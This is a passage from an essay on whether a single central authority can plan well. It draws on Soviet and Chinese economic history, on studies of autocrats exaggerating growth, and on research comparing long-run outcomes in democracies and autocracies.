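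The model is about popularity, but a long-term planner also needs to know things like whether a dike is sound. Much the same reasoning applies if an inspector could lose his job for reporting a crack. His superiors learn little from a favourable report if he would have written one even for a cracked dike. Fear of this kind distorted harvest reports before the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. After the Soviet census of 1937 produced unwelcome results, the government executed the officials in charge. A ruler can use troops to disperse a crowd without knowing how many people share its views, but force can't make up for not knowing that a dike is cracked.

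Elected governments also hide failures and punish people who report them. But opposition parties gain votes and newspapers gain readers by finding those failures, so the government's own inspectors aren't the only people looking for them.

### Official growth and night lights

Satellites provide one way to check what governments report. Luis Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official economic growth with night-time light recorded by satellites, which tends to increase as an economy grows and which a statistics office can't easily alter. He found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported income in autocracies than in democracies, and he estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent. His method did not assume that light measures income equally well in every country.

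The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of it gives the example of a government that reports a true growth rate of 2 per cent as 2.7 per cent. After twenty years, the economy would have grown by 49 per cent, but the official figures would show 70 per cent.

In an earlier version of the paper (2018), Martinez tested whether economic growth in autocracies produces less light because of differences in industry, urbanisation or access to electricity. None of these differences explained the gap. The gap also varied in ways that suggest deliberate exaggeration. It was larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among countries that had been eligible for a kind of development aid for poor countries, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify.

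In the national accounts, Martinez found the gap in investment and government spending, where the figures depend on the government's own estimates, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. This is good evidence that outside checks keep governments honest. It also suggests another weakness of a singleton, which would have no foreign trading partners to check its figures against.

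These results are weaker evidence that autocrats don't know how their economies are doing, because a ruler who inflates the growth figures himself may still have accurate ones. Martinez doesn't settle where the exaggeration starts, but he cites evidence that Chinese provincial officials exaggerate growth in their reports to the national government, so national leaders may be deceived too. Some leaders look for other sources. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. Such checks help leaders estimate factory output, but are less useful for judging whether children are learning at school.

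Decentralisation alone does not prevent false reporting. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024), another study based on night lights, found less manipulation in democracies and in countries more open to trade, but more in decentralised countries. This may be because local officials who compete for money or promotion also report their own results, so competition can reward false reports unless someone else checks the figures.

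### Different societies inside a singleton

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger of a single point of failure by keeping an "internal ecology of different societies". Regions could try different policies, people could move between them, and the central authority could copy whatever worked. Statisticians in one region could check the figures of another. This would restore several of the protections of a world of separate states.

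Much would depend on how the authority responded when a region proved it wrong. It would lose little by copying a region with better schools, but a vote against its own rule would be harder to accept, as Hong Kong's experience suggests. When China took over the city in 1997, it promised to leave Hong Kong's way of life unchanged for fifty years. In November 2019, after months of protest, pro-democracy candidates won control of seventeen of the city's eighteen district councils. To protect their authority, China's leaders imposed a national security law the following June and introduced vetting for election candidates in 2021. They left alone the city's currency and low taxes, which they found useful.

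A democratic world republic might be more tolerant, because voters could dismiss its government without abolishing the republic. Bostrom's definition requires only that a singleton be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, so it could still tolerate peaceful critics. Some states even let regions vote to leave, as Britain did in 2014 when it agreed to respect the result of Scotland's independence vote. Britain would have remained a state without Scotland, but a singleton that let a region become an independent power would no longer be a singleton.

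Even a tolerant singleton could learn from its regions only about policies it allowed to vary. The main reason to have a singleton is to enforce some rules everywhere, such as a ban on a dangerous weapon or a limit on launches into space, and exempting even one region could defeat the purpose. If such a rule were a mistake, as a worldwide ban on farming by a council of foragers would have been, no region would be free to show the benefits of doing otherwise.

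## What the Soviet and Chinese records show

Stalin and Mao both came close to being single planners inside very large countries. Stalin wanted to overtake the advanced capitalist economies in industrial output per head, and Mao wanted to pass Britain in steel production within fifteen years. Neither could be voted out, but their own officials and rival states still limited what they could do. Mao's successors gave provinces and private firms a good deal of freedom. The two countries therefore provide evidence about both central planning and what happens when a one-party government allows some competition.

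### Balancing steel against coal

According to Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders*, Soviet leaders worked out their planning system by trial and error after 1928, when Stalin started to industrialise the country and force peasants into collective farms. By the mid-1930s they were allocating supplies through *material balances*. For each important product, planners compared the expected supply from factories, stocks and imports with the amounts ministries requested. If ministries requested 120 tonnes of steel and only 100 was expected, planners had to order factories to make more, import some or cut the requests.

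When Soviet planners ordered more steel, they upset the balance between the supply of coal and the demand for it. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.8 tonnes of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes 0.05 tonnes of steel for rails and machinery. Making 20 more tonnes of steel then takes 16 more tonnes of coal, which takes another 0.8 tonnes of steel, and so on, for a total of 20.8 extra tonnes of steel. This sum is easy for two goods. But the Soviet economy had 12 million identifiable goods, and an annual plan included balances for fewer than 30,000, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017). Planners left out millions of goods and lumped millions more into broad categories. A plan for men's footwear could therefore balance while the shops had too many casual shoes and too few work boots.

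When the Soviet archives opened, historians found that planning had mattered less than most people supposed. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich report in *New Russian Economic History* that final plans often came late or not at all, that plans for different industries contradicted each other, and that officials kept changing them. Ministries and factories settled much of the detail by bargaining. One study of requests for vehicles in 1933 found that political favours, rather than economic criteria, explained who got the vehicles.

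The Soviet Union is therefore better evidence on whether a dictator who wants complete control can get it than on what a planner could achieve with it, because no Soviet planner ever had it. Stalin could have almost anyone shot, but his planners still lacked the time and the detailed information to tell every factory exactly what to make. They left many decisions to the people who knew the circumstances, as Hayek would have advised, but those people had few reliable prices to guide them and good reasons to mislead their superiors.

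### Why managers hid what they could make

Planners usually based a factory's next target on its latest output. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) calls this the *ratchet principle* and describes it as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A manager who does well earns a bigger bonus this year but faces a harder target later.

Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year when supplies arrive on time, but only 115 when they arrive late, which happens one year in four. Its first target is 100, and each later target equals the most it has ever made. The manager earns 100 roubles for meeting the target and 5 for each unit above it. If he makes 120 in a normal first year, he earns 200 roubles. After that he earns 100 only when supplies arrive on time, an average of 75 a year, so he can expect 500 over five years. If he instead makes 103 units in the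 first year and adds three each year, he reaches 115 in the fifth year, which he can make even if supplies are late. He earns 115 roubles every year, or 575 in all. Over the five years the country loses about fifty units of output, and the planners never learn how much the factory can make.

The ratchet alone does not always lead managers to hide capacity, and *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, also questions the usual view that it does. If supplies never failed, the manager would do better to produce at full capacity from the start, since he would then earn 600, but Soviet supplies often failed.

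In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, Weitzman (1976) analysed a Soviet reform meant to get managers to reveal how much their factories could produce. It based the bonus on how ambitious the target was as well as on whether the factory met it. For example, a manager might earn 3 roubles for each unit he volunteers to add to his target and 2 for each unit he makes beyond that, and lose 4 for each unit he falls short. If he can make 120 and his target starts at 100, he earns 60 by volunteering the full 20. Volunteering 10 would earn him 30 + 20 = 50, and volunteering 30 would earn him 90 − 40 = 50, so he earns most by being honest. But if planners use his answer to set next year's starting point, he has a reason to hide capacity again. To prevent this, they would have to convince him that they would ignore his answer when setting later targets.

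Inspectors did not solve the problem either. Even in the arms industry, a priority for Stalin, the army's own agents could not reject every faulty weapon, because the army needed weapons. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe how these agents agreed with the factories to report false quantities to the central government in return for better weapons.

### Factories that could not go bankrupt

The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified another weakness, which he called the *soft budget constraint*. Socialist governments covered the losses of state firms. The economist Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), explains that firms which could never close kept demanding more supplies and barely responded to prices, which led to shortages throughout the economy.

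Suppose steel rises from 100 to 130 a tonne, and a factory can turn a tonne into machines worth 110. A private owner stops buying. A manager with a soft budget keeps buying, because his ministry will cover the loss of 20. Hayek's canners cut back when tin became more expensive, but managers like this one would not. Even if Lange's planning board had found the right prices, they would have had little effect on managers who did not have to pay their own losses.

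Rescuing a half-built steelworks can look sensible, because closing it wastes the money already spent and puts people out of work. Managers can foresee the rescue, like the house-builders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. Elected governments rescue firms too, but a firm that depends on private lenders can run out of people willing to lend.

### Whether the plans made the country grow

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks that soft budgets helped in the 1930s. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, he argues that Soviet farms had far more workers than they needed. A firm that has to make a profit will not hire someone who costs 100 and produces 60. But if that person was adding almost nothing on the farm, the country gains nearly 60 when a factory hires him at a loss. Allen built a fifty-equation model of the Soviet economy and used it to estimate what total output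 would have been in 1939 under different policies.

| Policies assumed from 1928 | Output in 1939 (billions of 1937 roubles) |
|---|---|
| Firms hire only workers who cover their wages; investment as in the 1920s | 240.6 |
| The same, with much more investment in heavy industry | 290.3 |
| Soft budgets added | 348.3 |
| Collective farms added | 364.6 |

Actual output rose from 200.9 in 1928 to 344.9 in 1939. On these figures, investment in heavy industry and soft budgets account for all the growth. Allen also finds that consumption per head rose by about a quarter, mainly because many peasants moved to the cities, where people consumed more.

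Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, used Allen's data but came to a less favourable conclusion. They found that Russians had stayed on the land before 1914 mainly because industrial cartels and monopolies restricted output and employed too few people. Soviet output targets forced factories to expand, which removed much of this barrier. But productivity in farming and industry stayed well below its pre-war trend in almost every year. In their model, an economy that removed the monopoly distortions without the rest of Stalin's programme would have produced at least a third more manufactured goods than the Soviet Union did.

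They also found no sign of a big push. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts that factories become more productive when many industries expand together, but Soviet factories became less productive. The version published in 2017, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, makes the slightly weaker claim that big-push mechanisms were not a major driver of growth.

Allen and his critics agree that output targets and soft budgets moved people into factories quickly. They disagree mainly about what else could have done so. Allen compares the Soviet record with a market economy that leaves surplus workers on the farm, while Cheremukhin and colleagues compare it with an economy freed from its cartels. Nobody knows whether any Russian government would have broken up the cartels. The plans probably produced faster growth than a continuation of the 1920s would have, but this does not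 show that Russia needed a single planner to industrialise.

The case for collective farms is much weaker. They added less than 5 per cent to output in Allen's model, and he calls them a human catastrophe. In 1932 and 1933 the government took so much grain from the countryside that millions starved. Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite Natalya Naumenko's finding that collectivisation explains up to 52 per cent of the excess deaths in Ukraine and the weather no more than 8 per cent. Other research they describe found that the government took more grain from ethnically Ukrainian areas, where resistance to collectivisation had been stronger. Better information would not have saved many of these people, because Stalin's government was willing to let them die to get the grain. It did not reduce the compulsory deliveries and let peasants sell what was left at market until after the famine.

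Stalin's aims also affect how one should judge the rest of the record. By 1939 the Soviet Union was one of the world's two largest arms producers. It later became America's only strategic rival, with an economy less than half the size of America's. If its leaders wanted military power above all, as some historians argue, they largely achieved it. They did so partly by competing with other states. That competition also led them to fund space and nuclear power very generously, and these were the two civilian fields in which they excelled.

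### When the spare workers ran out

The methods of the 1930s stopped working once there were few underemployed peasants left to move. By 1970 Soviet growth was weakening, and by 1985 output per head had stopped rising. New factories stood partly empty because there were too few workers to staff them. The share of first-shift jobs without a worker rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12.2 per cent in 1985.

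In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen blames the decline on disastrous investment decisions and the diversion of researchers to the military. The government spent heavily on modernising old factories that it should have closed, and on mines and oil fields in Siberia. He argues that managers carried out the plans but the plans made no sense, whereas the usual explanation is that managers failed to carry them out. One estimate, based on a comparison with Canada, is that 14 million people lived in Russia's coldest regions who would not have settled there under a market economy.

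Most recent researchers put more weight on incentives. Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that the command economy declined mainly because it could not motivate individuals. Managers had little to gain from new technology, because planners would raise their targets after any improvement (the ratchet effect). Gregory also lists the planners' lack of knowledge among the causes, but he thinks the basic conflict between planners and producers led to sixty years of stalemate over reform.

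These explanations are compatible. Bad decisions from the top explain why the government put money into the wrong places, and bad incentives explain why so little innovation made up for it. Competition would have helped with both. A car maker with an obsolete factory loses customers to its rivals whether or not anyone in government notices, but an obsolete Soviet factory kept receiving workers and steel until someone in Moscow decided to stop supplying it. Nobody in Moscow with enough power made that decision for about fifteen years after growth began to weaken.

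### Grain quotas and the famine of 1959 to 1961

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. By the end of that year, officials had moved nearly all rural households into large communes. The state took grain from them to feed the cities and to pay for imported machinery. In the famine that followed, between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the countryside, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

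"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961", by Meng, Qian and Yared, finds that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years. The countryside as a whole kept enough grain to avoid a severe famine, had it been shared more evenly. Their explanation is that the government set each region's quota according to the harvest it expected, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quotas when the harvest failed.

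For example, suppose two regions with equal populations each need 75 units of grain to avoid starvation, and both harvest 20 per cent less than expected.

| | More productive region | Less productive region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 150 |
| Quota | 90 | 40 |
| Grain it should have kept | 110 | 110 |
| Actual harvest | 160 | 120 |
| Grain left after the quota | 70 | 80 |

The more productive region starves while the other has 5 units more than it needs. The state could have collected the same 130 units without starving anyone by taking 85 from the first region and 45 from the second. To do this, it would have needed to know the size of both harvests in time and act on that information.

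Meng and colleagues attribute the rigid quotas to a government that could not easily collect or respond to new information. They estimate that inflexible procurement accounts for roughly 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. The death rates follow the pattern Hayek's argument would predict, which strongly supports his view that a central authority cannot keep up with change. But by their estimate, more than half of the deaths had other causes, such as the collapse of farm output under the communes.

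Career incentives made the information worse. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen found that provinces took more grain when their leaders were close to promotion to full membership in the party's Central Committee. These leaders competed to report the largest harvest and deliver the most grain. This rivalry made the famine worse because they were judged by superiors who wanted good news, rather than by the people who had to live on the grain that was left.

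Mao's own choices also mattered. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who agreed with him. China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain that year. The government did not issue emergency orders to relax the communes until November 1960, sixteen months after Peng's letter, and it began importing large amounts of grain in 1961. Sen has argued that no country with regular elections and a free press has ever had a major famine, because ministers who ignored one would risk losing office. The delay after Peng's letter is good evidence for the part of Sen's argument about incentives, because Peng had at least told Mao about the failures.

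Correcting the underlying policy took much longer. In 1961 the leader of Anhui, one of the worst-affected provinces, let households farm their own plots in return for a fixed delivery, and harvests improved. Mao had the practice stopped in 1962, and it did not return until after his death.

### Trying a policy in one place first

In late 1978, eighteen farmers in the Anhui village of Xiaogang secretly divided their commune's land among their households. The provincial leader tolerated such arrangements, and by 1983 nearly all of China farmed this way. Anhui had tried much the same thing in 1961, but this time the leaders in Beijing were willing to learn from the experiment.

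Sebastian Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) describes how this became a regular method. Central leaders set broad aims and encourage local officials to try different ways of reaching them. If a trial goes well, the leaders publicise it, extend it to more places and eventually turn it into national policy. For example, they opened Shenzhen and three other coastal areas to foreign investors in 1980, and tested bankruptcy rules in the city of Shenyang before passing a national law. This is only part of what Hayek wanted, because local officials may propose and test policies, but the centre still decides what happens next.

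Competition between China's provinces gave officials a reason to take part. Khrushchev had tried something similar in 1957 by replacing many Soviet industrial ministries with more than 100 regional councils, a reform the Soviet leadership abandoned after he fell in 1964. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that regional leaders whose industries grew faster became more likely to win promotion. But growth rose only in regions with a wide range of industries and fell in specialised ones. If one region makes engines and its neighbour makes gearboxes, each leader can damage his rival by delivering late. China had about thirty largely self-contained provinces, so their leaders could compete without depending so much on each other.

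Heilmann found that policy trials in China worked well where local officials could gain from new businesses, but largely failed to improve social services such as health care. Nobody powerful gained from better services, and the people who did could not vote officials out.

The largest study of the method is Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025). According to the Becker Friedman Institute, they collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. The 2021 version of the paper reports that in more than 80 per cent of these, the ministry chose places that were more economically developed than average. Much of this bias came from officials' incentives, because a minister looks good when his trial succeeds and so has a reason to choose places where success is likely.

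Local politicians also tried unusually hard during trials, and other politicians did not match that effort when the policy went national. Wang and Yang conclude that the central government does not fully account for these distortions when it evaluates the results.

Suppose half of China's counties are rich and would gain 6 from a policy, while the other half are poor and would lose 2. The average gain would be 2. If three-quarters of the trial sites are rich, the trials show an average gain of 4. If extra effort by local officials adds another 2 at every site, the measured gain rises to 6, three times the true figure. The ministry could correct for the excess of rich sites by looking at rich and poor counties separately. Correcting for the extra effort is harder, because nobody knows how much of the gain came from it.

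The trials therefore give the centre knowledge it would otherwise lack, though its own officials' incentives distort some of it. This is a much milder failure than the famine. A policy that disappoints in a poor county wastes money and time, but the government can revise it. Even a badly designed trial is a great improvement on the communes, which officials imposed on hundreds of millions of people within months. But the country still depends on its leaders' willingness to hold trials, and they have allowed very few on questions that affect their own power.

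### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

The best evidence for long-term planning in China's record is the country's lead in clean technology. China makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries, and about half of the new cars sold there are electric or plug-in hybrids. The government began a research programme on electric vehicles in 2001, when hardly anyone wanted to buy one, and started subsidising them in selected cities in 2009. A 2012 plan called for total sales of 5 million by 2020, and about that many were on the road by the end of 2020. Few elected governments have supported a civilian industry so consistently for twenty years.

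The policy also had a sound reason. China could not easily catch up with foreign makers of petrol engines, who had a century's head start, but nobody was far ahead in electric cars. The leaders could see this without knowing which company would succeed.

The Chinese government left the choice of winners in electric cars largely to competition. BYD, now the largest Chinese maker of electric cars, started as a private battery company in 1995. Dozens of other firms entered, often with money from a city or province that wanted its own car industry, and most have failed or are losing money. In 2018 the government allowed Tesla to build a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner, which put more pressure on domestic firms. For petrol cars, the government had relied since the 1980s on joint ventures between state-owned firms and foreign companies, and after thirty years these had produced no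 strong Chinese exporter. Both programmes had patient support from the central government, but there was much more competition in electric cars.

China's central government came late to solar power. Suntech, the first big Chinese manufacturer, was founded in 2001 by a scientist who had trained in Australia, with backing from the city of Wuxi. It sold most of its panels in Europe, especially in Germany, where the government had guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. China introduced a national price guarantee only in 2011. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt two years later, and stronger firms took its place. Germany's elected government, a Chinese city and a private firm had therefore discovered the opportunity before Beijing fully backed it.

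Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimates that China spent at least $230 billion on support for electric vehicles between 2009 and 2023. Nobody has shown what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. These industries also attract attention because they succeeded, so a fair judgment of the planners also requires a study of a programme chosen without regard to its success, with the costs included.

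### What the shipyards cost

Shipbuilding comes closer to that. In the mid-2000s the central government named it a strategic industry and set out to make China the world's largest shipbuilder, which it became within a few years. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, used data on individual firms from 1998 to 2014 to estimate what the support cost and what would have happened without it. The government did not publish the subsidies, so they had to estimate those too. For instance, if a yard kept selling ships for less than they seemed to cost to build, they could infer that somebody was covering the difference.

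They estimate that support between 2006 and 2013 came to about $90 billion. Their short account, the Cato Institute's *Industrial Policy Implementation*, reports that the support raised investment by 140 per cent and China's share of the world market by more than 40 per cent. But about 70 per cent of the extra output replaced ships that other countries would have built, and Chinese shipyards' profits rose by less than a third of the cost of the subsidies. The programme also left the industry with many small firms and idle docks, and pushed down the world price of ships.

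Most of the money went to helping new firms enter, for example with cheap land. In *China's Industrial Policy*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur call these entry subsidies wasteful because they drew in small, inefficient yards. Subsidies for production and investment worked better because efficient firms could make more use of them. Rivalry between provinces added to the waste, since local governments controlled the land and each had a reason to want its own shipyard. In electric cars, the same rivalry helped produce strong firms, though it also produced many weak ones.

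The government also timed its spending badly. It spent heavily during the boom before 2008, when yards were already busy and expanding was expensive, and would have got more for its money in the slump that followed. Officials changed course fairly quickly, restricting new shipyards in 2009 and drawing up a "white list" a few years later of firms that would keep receiving support. But Barwick and colleagues found that the list did not include the most efficient firms. The officials chose worse than customers would have, perhaps because they did not know which firms were most efficient or because they favoured state-owned yards.

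The estimate shows that reaching a target is weak evidence of good planning. The same caution applies to the growth that Lane found in South Korea's targeted industries. The estimate does not prove that the Chinese programme failed to achieve the government's aims. A government might accept a low financial return if it wanted cheaper freight for its exporters or the capacity to build a large navy, and China now has more warships than any other country.

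### The plan for 2026 to 2030

China's Communist Party adopted its proposals for the country's current five-year plan in October 2025. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in computer chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. They also name longer-term industries, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and robots controlled by AI. Under the proposals, manufacturing is to keep a "reasonable" share of the economy, and households are to consume noticeably more of what the country produces.

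In chips and machine tools, Chinese planners are in much the same position as Park's officials were when they studied Japan. Foreign companies already make what China wants to make, so engineers know that it is possible and roughly how to do it. American export controls have also given Chinese firms a strong reason to try. In fusion and quantum computing, nobody knows which design will work, so Popper's argument about future knowledge applies fully. There is a stronger case in these fields for letting several teams compete and cutting off those that fail.

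The party also wants to reduce the competition that produced its best results. After years of price wars in solar panels and electric cars, it promises in the proposals to curb "involution", the officials' term for competition so intense that nobody profits. Some of the excess comes from local governments that keep failing firms alive, and ending those rescues would harden what Kornai called soft budget constraints. But if officials decide which firms survive, they will have to choose better than they did for the shipbuilding white list.

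## How democracies and autocracies compare on long-term results

The Chinese Communist Party governed during both the famine of 1959 to 1961 and the boom that began twenty years later. More generally, growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, a pattern economists call the *autocratic gamble*. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found this pattern in data on more than 180 countries, some of it going back to 1789. It appears both across countries and within the same country over time.

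### The size of the gamble

Millemaci and colleagues measured this risk from 1960 to 2019. They split each country's history into decades and counted a decade as democratic or autocratic only if the country had that kind of government throughout.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of country-decades | 291 | 450 |
| Average growth a year | 2.37% | 1.40% |
| Standard deviation | 1.83 | 3.44 |
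| Slowest decade | −4.46% | −13.25% |
| Fastest decade | 10.45% | 13.33% |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical decade lies from the average. If growth in each group followed a bell curve, about 15 per cent of autocratic decades would have growth above 5 per cent a year, against 8 per cent of democratic ones. But the economy would shrink in 34 per cent of autocratic decades and only 10 per cent of democratic ones. Since the sample also contains more autocratic decades, about three-quarters of the fast-growing decades would be autocratic. A list of economic miracles will therefore consist mostly of autocracies, even though the average autocracy grows more slowly. The true difference in average growth may be larger if autocracies exaggerate their growth as much as the night lights suggest.

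Economic growth in an autocracy seems to depend on who the autocrat is. In a 2005 study that Millemaci and colleagues cite, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken looked at leaders who died in office, because the timing of such deaths is largely random. Growth tended to change after an autocrat died but not after a democratic leader did, and it changed more where the autocrat had faced few constraints.

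Autocrats may differ in how much they care about their people, or they may all be selfish but face different circumstances. Some, like Olson's stationary bandit, gain from growth or need it to stay in power, while others gain more by looting.

### Long-term benevolence

Millemaci and colleagues found a way to test the first explanation. A benevolent ruler should want good schools and clinics for his people as well as growth, while a selfish one may want only growth. So if growth varies widely among autocracies because some rulers are more benevolent than others, some autocracies should also do exceptionally well on schools and clinics.

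Millemaci and colleagues built their measure from six ratings by Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg research project that asks experts to score countries' political institutions. Three ratings cover whether leaders defending important decisions give reasons in public, appeal to the common good, and acknowledge counterarguments. The other three cover whether the government spends on public goods rather than favours for particular groups, guarantees everyone a good basic education, and guarantees everyone good basic health care. They wanted ratings that a new government could change fairly quickly, so they avoided measures such as adult literacy, which mostly reflects the decisions of earlier governments.

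They combined the six ratings by *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of what they have in common. The weights were nearly equal, so the result is close to a simple average. They call this measure long-term benevolence, and it accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the ratings.

Norway and Denmark ranked highest for 2010 to 2019. Singapore, in twentieth place, was the only autocracy in the top twenty. Paraguay was the only democracy in the bottom twenty. Several of the autocracies in that group grew quickly, including Turkmenistan at 6.3 per cent a year, Bangladesh at 5.4 and Cambodia at 5.2. Despite this growth, their rulers evidently did little for equal schooling or health care.

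Democracies also differ from autocracies in their history and geography, which might explain their higher scores. After adjusting for religion, legal tradition, climate, location and population density, Millemaci and colleagues still found that democracies scored more than 0.85 of a standard deviation higher in every decade. One standard deviation is about the difference between Norway and Australia in the latest ranking. Democracies' lead narrowed from 1.6 standard deviations in the 1960s to just under 1 in the 2010s. When the researchers let a statistical procedure choose which adjustments to make, the lead fell to 0.74 in the 1990s and 0.81 in the 2000s.

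Countries may also differ in ways that nobody has measured. To account for this, the study uses two historical facts that help predict which countries are democratic today. Countries with a lot of land suited to irrigation tend to be less democratic, and those with long exposure to the medieval Church, whose marriage rules broke up powerful clans, tend to be more democratic. Estimates based on these facts mostly show a larger gap. They are reliable only if irrigation and the Church affect today's schools and clinics through democracy alone, which is doubtful, and Millemaci and colleagues advise caution.

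### Whether a few autocracies excel

Autocracies could have a low average score and still include a few outstanding ones, so Millemaci and colleagues compared the whole range of scores. They found that democracies have *first-order stochastic dominance* over autocracies. This means that for any pass mark, the share of democracies that reach it is at least as large as the share of autocracies, and for some pass marks it is larger.

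Suppose four democracies score 3, 5, 7 and 8, and four autocracies score 1, 2, 5 and 7. If the pass mark is 4, three democracies and two autocracies pass. At 6, two democracies and one autocracy pass, and at 8, only one democracy passes. No pass mark favours the autocracies, so the democracies dominate, even though the best autocracy beats two of them. Now suppose the democracies grow at 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent and the autocracies at −4, 0, 3 and 7 per cent. All four democracies and only two autocracies reach 1 per cent, but one autocracy and no democracy reaches 5 per cent, so neither group dominates.

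The real data look like this example. Someone willing to risk an economic collapse for a chance of very fast growth could reasonably choose autocracy based on the growth figures. The benevolence scores offer no similar reason to choose it, because high scores are also more common among democracies. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that some autocracies probably grow rapidly because of their rulers' self-interest.

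By contrast, an earlier study by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu found that life expectancy and primary school enrolment, like growth, varied more among autocracies than among democracies. Millemaci and colleagues reply that such measures, especially life expectancy, change too slowly to be attributed to the government in office. That is a good reply for life expectancy but a weaker one for enrolment, which a government can raise within a few years by building schools, as Suharto's dictatorship did in rural Indonesia.

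### Whether the measure favours democracies

Three of the six ratings concern public debate, and respecting counterarguments is close to what many people mean by democracy. Democracies might therefore score well on this measure almost by definition. The averages for each rating help show how serious this problem is.

| Rating | Democracies | Autocracies | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
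| Leaders give reasons | 1.69 | −0.32 | 1.6 |
| Leaders appeal to the common good | 1.25 | −0.13 | 1.2 |
| Leaders respect counterarguments | 1.40 | −0.66 | 1.5 |
| Spending goes to public goods | 1.38 | −0.05 | 1.2 |
| Equal basic education | 1.57 | −0.22 | 1.2 |
| Equal basic health care | 1.71 | −0.39 | 1.3 |

The gap between democracies and autocracies is somewhat larger for debate than for spending, schools and health, but it is large for all six ratings. A ruler gives up nothing by appealing to the common good, and an autocracy has the highest score for it in the dataset. Millemaci and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the ratings for spending, schools and health, and democracies still dominated, so the result does not depend on counting debate as a form of benevolence.

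The democracies' lead depends partly on money. Without the countries that were already rich, the democracies' average for education falls from 1.57 to 0.86, while the autocracies' stays at −0.22. The experts may also be biased, since someone who admires a country's elections may rate its schools better than they deserve.

To test the measure, Millemaci and colleagues compared it with other signs of good government. Countries that score well also tend to have better official statistics, stronger environmental policies and higher spending on education. A more demanding test used data from 85 countries over five-year periods. When a country's score rose by one point, its public investment over the next five years tended to rise by about half a percentage point of national income, after allowing for its earlier investment. A second statistical method gave a similar but less certain result.

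The narrower measure, which leaves out the three debate ratings, fails this check because it doesn't predict later public investment. Millemaci and colleagues think it misses the habit of careful decision-making, which the debate ratings capture. They may be right, but the narrower measure is also the one that best answers the criticism that the ratings are biased. Predicting investment wouldn't prove foresight in any case, since a government can also invest in wasteful projects, such as Concorde or shipyards that sit idle.

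I would put more weight on a different limitation, which is that none of the six ratings records how far ahead a government plans.

A government may guarantee good schools to win the votes of today's parents, without thinking about 2070. Millemaci and colleagues suggest that Singapore ranks only twentieth because they set out to measure benevolence as well as how far ahead governments plan. They left out environmental sustainability because the records are too short. Their study is good evidence that democracies more often do things that benefit their citizens later, but it cannot show which kind of government would build a flood barrier sooner.

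### Democratisation and growth

Comparing a country's record before and after it becomes democratic avoids some of these problems. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20 per cent in the long run. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. The estimate therefore accounts for each country's income over the previous four years.

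They estimate that democracy raises income by about 0.79 per cent in the first year, and that the economy then closes about 3.7 per cent of the remaining distance to its new long-run path each year. The long-run effect is therefore 0.79 ÷ 0.037, or about 21 per cent. Leaving aside short-run fluctuations, a country would need about eighteen years to get half of that gain.

The result therefore depends heavily on how slowly economies adjust. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, argue that the usual method makes adjustment look much slower than it is, because it assumes that new technology raises income at the same rate everywhere. They reanalysed the same data without that assumption, leaving out countries with too few years of figures. In two further versions, they also let countries adjust at different speeds.

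| Estimate | First-year effect | Distance closed each year | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 0.79% | 3.7% | 21% |
| Pesaran and Smith, different growth trends | 0.95% | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| The same, with different speeds of adjustment | 1.29% | 21.8% | 5.9% |
| The same, only countries whose regime changed | 1.50% | 34.8% | 4.3% |

The first-year effect is no smaller than before, but the economy settles sooner, so the benefit has less time to build up. The margins of error are wide. The 5.8 per cent estimate, for example, is compatible with a range from a loss of about 1 per cent to a gain of about 13 per cent. None of the three new estimates clearly rules out zero, but all rule out 20 per cent.

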